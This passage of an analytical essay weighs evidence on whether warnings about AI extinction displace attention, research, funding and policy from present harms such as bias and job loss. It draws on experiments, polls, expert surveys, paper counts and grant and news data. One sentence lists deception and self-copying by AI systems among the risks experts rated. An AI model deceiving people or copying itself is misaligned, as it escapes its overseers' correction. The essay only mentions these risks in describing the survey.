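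The only hint of displacement is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower (adjusted P = 0.051, just above the usual threshold). Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a fall of 0.1. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and every participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might help explain the gap, and so might selection, because −0.42 stands out partly as the most negative of many results.

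The impact measure is also the hardest to interpret. In Study 3, people rated existential risks well below present harms for capability and likelihood, but gave the two about the same score for impact. Many people probably gave a high score to anything that sounded bad, rather than judging that human extinction matters about as much as misinformation or job losses. Such high scores leave little room on the scale to detect a change in priorities.

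### What the experiments leave open

Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the distraction argument is about years of coverage. A single exposure might have an effect that is too small to measure or that fades by the next day. By February 2024, the control group had also had almost a year to hear about the pause letter and the statement on extinction. If that publicity had already lowered the control group's ratings of concern about present harms, the experiments could detect only any further reduction caused by the five headlines.

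Ratings also don't measure whether a risk is on someone's agenda. A person can be certain that hiring software discriminates, rate that risk 9 out of 10, and then not think about it for months. Zhu's polls were biased towards finding competition between risks, while Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales are biased against finding it, because a person can give every risk a 10. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks in their first two studies, but their published article discusses only the ratings.

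Another limitation is that the experiments compare headlines about extinction with no headlines. Critics complain that such stories take the place of stories about bias or surveillance, and editors make that substitution before anyone reads the news. A closer test would give people a news feed for several months, replace some stories about present harms with stories about extinction, and then ask which laws they wanted first.

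A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes is more cautious than the title of the article. In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

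### Longer warnings, smaller samples

Later experiments have given people more to read, though none repeats the test properly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms matters. To check that one reading session could change anybody's views, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. They kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

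Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They found overwhelming evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse (a factor of about 147,000). Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (a factor of 37). Their views on whether AI would replace human workers probably stayed the same, since the data were seven times more probable if nothing had changed. The result for loss of human control, the topic closest to superintelligence, was inconclusive.

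This fits Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because alarming articles did not make automation seem any more remote. But the questions about work covered whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer AI to them, not how much job losses matter. The packet also mixed catastrophic risks with other social harms, and everyone in this part of the study read it, so there was no comparison group.

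*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an even longer exposure, a Harvard book talk in March 2026, and compares the audience's views on existential risk before and after it. People who go to a book talk on a subject are unlikely to resemble the general public, and a survey about existential risk alone can't show whether concern about anything else fell.

### Which warnings make people act

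In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would be most likely to make Americans act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. An average participant therefore saw each message three or four times.

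Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had a modest positive score, while people tended to pick those about inequality and mental health as the least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One very unpopular message, about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made its user doubt reality, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Scores varied least between messages on the children theme, so its high score is less likely to depend on the wording of a single message. The test also measured which message people preferred, without requiring them to sign anything.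 In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Respondents pick one message from each set of four, so the method measures the relative appeal of the themes. It can't show whether hearing about extinction makes people less willing to act on jobs. The results do suggest that people find extinction less appealing than other themes. If so, warnings about it are unlikely to draw away many people who would otherwise campaign about jobs or children. But a campaigner who uses a rare television interview to talk about extinction may still miss a chance to build support for rules of any kind.

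Trippenbach and colleagues report a test and also argue for a communication strategy. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI risk. They want rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, and they propose to get them by campaigning about jobs and children first. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. Present harms would then help to put superintelligence on the agenda, the reverse of the effect claimed in the distraction argument. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could stall if legislators settled for age limits on chatbots. People in AI ethics might add that the campaigners would have little reason to continue once they had the audits they wanted.

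Extinction also ranked last in a larger British trial, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, who read about different harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

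In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to measure how reading about each harm affected actions such as signing. That comparison would be more useful than the index because it could show whether people who read about extinction were less willing to support regulation in general. The essay gives only the total number of signatures. It also contrasts the 300 people at an extinction protest in London in February 2026 with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The contrast is striking but unfair, since signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march.

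Extinction came last in both the American test and the British trial. The order of the other themes evidently depends on the country, the list of alternatives and how researchers ask the question. Jobs, for example, led the American test but did only moderately well in the British trial, which included environmental harms as an option.

### What the public worries about

Polls give a similar ranking, but AI as a whole comes low on the list. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about AI itself, 60 per cent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about jobs. Biased software and superintelligence therefore both have to compete for public concern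 with problems such as war and unemployment.

Estimates of how many people fear loss of control vary widely. The forum essay reports that concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, say that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent across polls. Their account deserves more trust, but the gap suggests that small changes in a question can produce large changes in the answer.

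The publicity after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 offers a rough national test. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought so, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Around half said so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

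If 80 per cent of people hold one view and 80 per cent hold another, at least 60 per cent must hold both. So after three weeks of headlines about extinction, a clear majority of Americans wanted the government to prioritise both human control and jobs. This is good evidence that the same person can hold both concerns. As with the ratings in the experiments, though, respondents did not have to choose between them. They might also have taken "human control" to mean control of a drone or a customer service bot as easily as control of a superintelligence.

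Earlier polls suggest that the publicity did little to change American opinion about the pace of AI. In February, 63 per cent said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 per cent in early May. The polls are only loosely comparable because the pollsters worded their questions differently. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75 per cent said "too quickly", which is higher than the AP-NORC figure seven months later.

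Polls that repeat a question word for word measure changes in attitudes more reliably, and they also show slow movement. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50 per cent a year earlier, a change within the margin of error. Nobody has yet published results for the same question from after September.

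In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry grew during the September warnings. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, identifies privacy and trust as the leading concerns, which suggests that the warnings had not displaced present harms from people's minds. Privacy was also prominent before the warnings. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 per cent of British adults in a June survey deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

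Worry about jobs was widespread in America before September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News found in May that a majority still expected AI to take jobs away, as it had over the previous year. Present harms have evidently remained a major public concern through three years of warnings about extinction, though polls can't rule out that concern would have been greater without those warnings.

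Broad public concern does not necessarily put pressure on legislators. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, starting from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. If voters worry about AI but don't choose between parties because of it, politicians are fairly free to decide which AI problems to take up.

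### What AI researchers put first

Researchers are more worried about catastrophe than the public is, but they don't agree on a first priority either. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how much harm 24 risks might do by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

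On a severity scale from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49. The concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, so the order of the top five means very little. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent the concentration of power and 22.1 per cent disinformation. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would give each 12.5 per cent, so even the most common choice was only about twice as popular as chance would make it.

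The list doesn't divide neatly into present harms and superintelligence. Dangerous capabilities include deception and self-copying by AI systems, while disinformation is already common. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at about 17 per cent if governments and companies take no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions they put it at 9 per cent, slightly below the 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment, an order that would surprise many people in AI ethics.

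Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, as a catastrophe, so these percentages are not estimates of extinction. Catastrophe was the top of the scale, which means a severe recession could fall in the same category as the end of humanity. The scale therefore hides the difference that the expected-value argument for prioritising existential risk depends on. The estimates also stop at 2030, which leaves out anything that superintelligence might do later. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, including one that required 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

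Direct survey questions about extinction get a wide range of answers. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tries to explain the range and reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Some of them might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who study those arguments closely often found them convincing to begin with, so a link between familiarity and worry would not show which side was right.

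## Counts of papers, guidelines and grants

Researchers may worry about one problem and work on another, but their papers, co-authorships and grant applications show what they work on. Counting how many of these concern present harms is the most direct way to look for signs that superintelligence arguments have displaced research and funding on those harms. The results depend on how each count separates the topics, and they can't show how many papers on bias people would have written if nobody had discussed superintelligence.

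### Guidelines from before the 2023 warnings

In the late 2010s, governments, companies and charities published many ethical guidelines for AI. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, analysed 200 of them from 37 countries. They merged two public lists, one kept by AlgorithmWatch, and searched the web for more. Team members divided the reading, and then one person reviewed everything to keep the coding consistent.

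The documents were sorted into three categories by the worry behind them. About 47 per cent dealt mainly with problems of current systems, such as discrimination and opacity. Another 52 per cent combined short-term and long-term problems. Only three documents, or 1.5 per cent, dealt mainly with long-term problems such as superintelligence.

The mixed category, at 52 per cent, includes guidelines that look ahead to job losses, autonomous weapons or environmental damage, so a document could be counted there without mentioning superintelligence. The study therefore shows that almost none of the guidelines put superintelligence first, but not how many discussed it.

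These figures are dated, since 129 of the 200 documents are from 2017 to 2019, after Bostrom's book and Crawford and Calo's complaint about distraction, but before ChatGPT and the pause letter. Corrêa and colleagues had the opposite complaint, calling the lack of attention to safety "alarming". They also found that guidelines rarely mentioned labour rights, sustainability or truthfulness. These topics concern harms that AI does today, and three documents about the distant future can hardly be the reason they got so little attention.

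Corrêa and colleagues read documents in only five languages and found just one from Africa. They give no measure of how often two readers would have coded a document the same way. A mention in a guideline also commits its publisher to little, since 98 per cent of the documents proposed rules with no legal force.

### Papers at the main conferences

A conference paper takes months to write, so papers are a better measure of what researchers give up. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 phrases typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. In a test, the phrases alone wrongly selected 41 per cent of the papers that were not about safety and 56 per cent of those that were not about ethics. They therefore used a Google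 language model to check whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller called a paper pure if all its matching phrases came from one list. By this test, 2,959 papers were purely about ethics, 2,874 were purely about safety and 609 were mixed. The first two counts are nearly equal, so they give no sign that one field had driven the other out.

The tie depends on which venues Roytburg and Miller counted. Their sample includes two well-established ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, which supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, and one specialised conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which supplied 112. They also left out preprints, where a good deal of safety research appears.

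A bigger problem for the question of displacement is the study's broad definition of safety. Its phrases include "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules), "red teaming" and "interpretability" as well as "existential risk". One example of a safety paper in the instructions to the language model is a new method for making language models produce less harmful content, which helps people who use chatbots today. The number of papers about superintelligence must be far smaller than 2,874, though the study gives no separate figure.

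Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in who works with whom. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp. They describe the division as a structural schism, but some of their other results make it look milder:

- Just over half of these authors had matched phrases from both lists across their papers, so many of them belong wholly to neither camp.
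- Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other. Random labels would have given 21.5 per cent. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to the other camp than to their own.
- The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. With the labels shuffled at random the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific people and has little to do with the quarrel.

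That two groups of researchers rarely write papers together is weak evidence that one displaces the other's work. Heart surgeons rarely write papers with dermatologists, but this doesn't suggest that heart surgery takes patients away from dermatology.

### Growth from 2021 to 2025

Six-year totals don't show changes within that period. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives yearly counts for six of the same conferences. Its categories are different, and "security and safety" is again much broader than superintelligence.

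| Year | Fairness and bias | Change | Security and safety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 150 | | 215 | |
| 2022 | 169 | +13% | 285 | +33% |
| 2023 | 212 | +25% | 276 | −3% |
| 2024 | 408 | +92% | 521 | +89% |
| 2025 | 462 | +13% | 641 | +23% |

The number of papers on fairness and bias nearly doubled in 2024. If the extinction warnings of spring 2023 had pulled researchers away from bias, the loss should have appeared mostly in that year, because papers take months to write and review. Over the whole period, the number of papers on both subjects roughly tripled, and fairness's share of the combined total went from 41 per cent in 2021 to 42 per cent in 2025.

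This is probably the best evidence on research, because it covers the years before and after the warnings with the same method. It rules out a collapse of work on bias, but that work may still have grown more slowly than it would have without the warnings. There is also some reason to suspect that more work was needed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. The annual number of recorded incidents grew faster than the number of papers on fairness.

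Safety research seems unlikely to have held back research on near-term ethics. Stanford HAI finds that papers on all kinds of responsible AI, including fairness, safety, privacy and transparency, have stayed at about 8 per cent of papers at the large general conferences since 2019. Most of the remaining papers try to make AI more capable or more useful. A doctoral student who decides against studying bias has many options besides AI safety, most of them better paid.

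In 2025 safety did grow faster, by 23 per cent against 13 per cent. One year is not enough to establish a trend. Any effect of the much larger wave of warnings in September 2026 will not appear in conference papers before 2027.

### How rarely the two fields discuss each other

Researchers can also lose time to the dispute itself, by writing about superintelligence to criticise it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found very little of this in a set of 3,555 papers. The set includes everything published at AIES and FAccT since 2018, and about as many safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

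GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the papers and scored each from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Of all the papers, 95.4 per cent scored low on both and were classed as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's framing.

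Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics, or about one in every 70 ethics papers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety. People who publish on hiring software and facial recognition write very little about superintelligence, whatever its effect on magazines and television.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores show only that papers didn't discuss them, and most of the researchers were probably writing about something else. The fields could also compete for the same resources without mentioning each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding and list its influence on the dispute as an open question.

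The count of 32 is also inexact. To check the model, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 it had first put in the three rarer groups and 100 of the disengaged ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the model was only moderate at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the final figures do not come from an independent check. The sample of 100 is also small compared with the roughly 3,400 disengaged papers. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could plausibly be wrong about 3 per cent of the rest, or another hundred papers, though confrontation would still be rare.

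### Robot rights and biased software

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) argue in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that AI ethics gives too much attention to whether machines might one day deserve moral or legal rights, and too little to people whom biased software is hurting now. They claim to have found this neglect by comparing the number of publications on the two subjects, along with the grants and policy documents linked to them.

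| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Scholars have written slightly more about robot rights than about bias, but per publication, research on bias has three times as many grants and more than seven times as many policy documents.

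Karthikeyan and Boudourides take these figures as confirmation. They say a blind spot exists when the two literatures are about the same size but bias research gets more grants and more use in policy, because scholars are then out of step with the institutions around them. This test is strange because it treats greater support for bias research from funders and governments as stronger evidence that bias is in a blind spot. It also fits badly with an earlier passage in the paper, which describes research on harms to people as comparatively underfunded.

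The figures count against displacement in money and law. Suppose the strict zero-sum assumption is true, and every grant for robot rights would otherwise have gone to research on bias. With $S$ grants for the speculative subject and $B$ for bias, research on bias would have lost a share of

$$\frac{S}{S+B} = \frac{1384}{1384+3808} \approx 27\%.$$

For policy documents the same calculation gives 13 per cent. These figures are upper limits, since much of the money and attention would surely have gone elsewhere. The limit for publications is 53 per cent, so if robot rights displaced anything, the effect could be largest in scholars' own writing. Karthikeyan and Boudourides do not claim that it did, and they say explicitly that their results do not imply a zero-sum contest.

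Differences between disciplines may explain some of the gap in grants. Much research on bias is done in computer science, where projects need programmers and computing time, while a philosopher writing about the moral status of robots needs little beyond a salary and a library. The study also counts grants rather than their value, which can range from ten thousand dollars to ten million. The gap in grants per publication narrowed in the final year because the figure for bias research had fallen from its peak.

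Robot rights also concerns what people might owe to machines, which is a different speculative subject from the danger that a superintelligence might harm people. A machine that could suffer might have a claim to protection even if it were fairly stupid, and a superintelligence could kill everyone even if it felt nothing. The two subjects have different supporters as well. Several billionaires and heads of AI companies have funded or publicly endorsed work on extinction, so the limit of 27 per cent for robot rights can't simply be applied to superintelligence. Superintelligence could still, like robot rights, be the subject of many journal articles and few laws.

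### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues relied on data that Grunewald collected in late 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The data covered Google searches, followers on Twitter (now X) and foundation grants. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

Grunewald chose 14 search topics, people and organisations associated with present harms, such as "algorithmic bias", Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. Search interest in 11 of them was higher after the spring of 2023 than between the release of ChatGPT and the warnings. It fell for autonomous weapons and, slightly, for Emily Bender and the Alan Turing Institute.

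Interest in AI was rising generally at the time, so Grunewald also fitted a statistical model that tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI as a whole. The estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics. For the other four, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.

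Grunewald treats copyright as the one possible case of displacement, but the uncertainty range for "AI ethics" also lies just below zero, from −0.24 to −0.02. The effect is very small, and with 14 tests, one or two such results could occur by chance. The model also assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search at once, but the release of GPT-4 may well have done so.

A plausible explanation for the positive results for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League is that journalists reporting on the warnings needed somebody to disagree with them, and well-known critics were available. Critics also gained followers at least as fast during the warnings as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump at around that time or just after. This was attention to people who talk about present harms, but some of it probably went to their opinions about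 extinction rather than to harms such as wrongful arrests.

Grants are better evidence because organisations can use them to hire people. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on people and society, without saying over what period.

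In the year when talk of extinction became common, some of the best-known organisations working on present harms raised more money than before. But the sample is tiny and includes only famous organisations with sympathetic funders. A small charity that helps people appeal against automated benefit decisions might have had a much worse year. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before anybody signed the pause letter.

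### How AI safety built its field

Growth in ethics doesn't mean that the two fields grew in the same way. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people worried about AI's long-term dangers turned a set of philosophical ideas into a profession. They identify four activities that held the community together:

1. Web forums and career advice, which brought people in and told them where they could be most useful.
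2. Forecasting, which gave them shared estimates of when advanced AI might arrive.
3. Research papers, many of which they discussed on the same forums.
4. Prize competitions, which paid newcomers to work on problems the community had chosen.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates online and takes a job building language models. Several years later, the student notices that the same community is shaping what technology companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues think this spread across institutions secures the community's continuing influence.

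In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up by committing large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through a grant-making body called the Future Fund. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later that year and the fund dissolved, but the community around these causes carried on.

The collapse is a small test of the zero-sum assumption. If the Future Fund had drawn on a fixed budget for AI's problems, its disappearance should have left more money for research on bias. But the money came from Bankman-Fried's own business and was lost when the business failed. A donor who gives to AI safety because of an argument about future generations might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or malaria nets, or not given at all. Public research budgets are different, because a government that sets aside a fixed sum for AI research does have to divide it.

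The same question arises about careers. O'Sullivan complained that young researchers follow money and prestige towards superintelligence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem, apart from traditional academia. Whether AI ethics lost these researchers depends on what they would have done instead. Some might have studied fairness, but much of the recruiting took place within effective altruism, whose members are at least as likely to have come from work on global poverty or animal welfare. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity in that movement, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI that can match human abilities. This drew attention away from its other recommended careers, which were mostly outside AI.

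For someone who cares about malaria, this may be a serious case of displacement, but it differs from the loss that most critics of superintelligence describe.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their study, so it can't show that AI safety grew at the expense of AI ethics. It does show that AI safety had an organised way of finding and placing people. If AI ethics had nothing comparable, its advocates could have lost influence without losing any researchers or funding, because an official looking for an adviser would have found more candidates from AI safety.

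### Funding since 2023

Both sides have gained large new funding commitments since Grunewald's survey. For present harms, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and pledged 500 million dollars over five years. Its themes include democracy, education, work and the arts. For safety research, Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor and now called Coefficient Giving, offered about 40 million dollars for technical work in a single round in early 2025. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that started at 15 million pounds.

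These amounts are too hard to compare to show which side has more money. A five-year pledge is different from a single round of grants, and AI companies employ many safety researchers without reporting how much they spend on them. The companies also pay for some work on fairness. The figures do show that foundations interested in present harms kept increasing their support for two years after the extinction warnings began.

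In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research in computer science, said it had ended grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including some on diversity and on misinformation. Research on discrimination by software was plainly exposed to such cuts. The stated reasons came from the new administration's politics and had nothing to do with superintelligence. Someone who looked only at totals, and saw funding for bias research fall while funding for safety rose, could easily make the mistake of thinking that safety research had displaced bias research.

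In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human subjects, such as interviews with people affected by an AI system or experiments on how chatbots influence their users. The researchers agreed that such work was valuable, though those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less. The researchers named lack of time, funding and participants as the main obstacles.

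This area is more plausibly neglected than fairness as a whole. Some present harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are nearly impossible to measure without studying people, and running a test on a model is cheaper than recruiting a thousand volunteers. Bo and colleagues also found resistance from supervisors and institutions. A preference for quick, technical work would produce the same shortage even if no one had chosen superintelligence over present harms, and it could hold back studies of both.

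### Paid fellows in legislatures

Funders can affect the agenda by paying for policy staff as well as research. Members of the United States Congress have small staffs, few of whom know much about AI, and outside organisations offer them experts for free. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which chose the fellows and paid their salaries. Critics told Politico that the arrangement would lead lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes and favour rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to think.

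Competition for Senate staff time is a more plausible route to displacement than any other in this section. A conference can accept more papers, and a new donor can bring new money, but a senator may have only one or two people working on technology. If one of them spends the spring drafting a licensing scheme for the largest models, that person can't spend the same time drafting a bill on hiring software. A small amount of money can therefore have a comparatively large effect.

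Both technology companies and donors concerned about catastrophic risk pay for AI fellows in Congress. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. A company that wants fewer rules of any kind has as much reason to pay for a fellow as a donor who fears extinction. In an office without a fellow, a lobbyist might do the work, or nobody might.

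The fellowships show access, but critics have tended to treat them as proof of influence. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the AI bills that each office sponsored before and after a fellow arrived with bills from similar offices that applied for a fellow and didn't get one. If offices with fellows sponsored more bills on catastrophic risk and just as many on discrimination, the fellows would have added to the agenda. Catastrophic risk would have displaced discrimination if the number of bills on discrimination fell relative to the other offices.

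## What news media and legislators talk about

Legislators' speeches, hearings and reports are public, as is much of the news, and researchers have counted which AI risks come up in both. In most of these counts, extinction comes up far less often than job loss, discrimination, fraud and other more ordinary harms. But the counts all end before September 2026, when talk of extinction surged, and counting topics can miss how a few sentences change what everyone else discusses.

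### Risks in the news from 2022 to 2024

The broadest count of news coverage is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected 42,853 free-to-read English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative impact of AI, then to summarise each impact and sort it by type.

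| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative impact |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive, sexual or violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count under several headings. Existential risks appeared in 6.7 per cent of articles in North America and 9.0 per cent in Europe, which tied with the Middle East for the highest share. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles.

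These shares put a rough upper limit on how far existential risk displaced other harms in the news. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk. If every one of them would otherwise have been about some other harm, and none already mentioned one, the other harms would have had about 1,180 more articles on top of roughly 15,130, a gain of 8 per cent. The real loss was surely smaller, because plenty of articles mention both bias and extinction. But the figures are averages over 34 months, and the share could have been several times higher for a few weeks in spring 2023. They also give a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph at the end of a business column.

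The sorting was imperfect too. Allaham and colleagues began with twelve categories and dropped six because GPT-4o too often failed to recognise them. In the remaining six, it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that human readers had found. If it missed 30 per cent of the existential cases and wrongly included none, the true share would be about 10 per cent. But the category was broader than superintelligence, since it included wars and cyber conflicts that might follow a loss of control. The sample also excludes newspapers behind paywalls, which legislators may be more likely to read.

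Environmental damage is the only harm in the table that received less coverage than existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk most often (9.1 per cent, against 6.8 per cent for left-leaning ones) and rarely mentioned environmental damage (0.7 per cent). This pattern could mean that existential risk displaced environmental damage in their coverage, but the politics of climate change could also explain it. Even if other stories did displace environmental ones, they may have been stories about jobs and elections, which took up far more room than existential risk.

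### What academics list and what journalists report

The same three researchers compared news coverage with academic work in a July 2025 study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They sorted the harms in 12,385 news articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of published lists of AI risks. Journalists wrote more about harms that people can already see. Misinformation, for example, ranked last of the seven categories in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news. The academic papers put more emphasis on failures of AI systems themselves, the category that includes loss of control.

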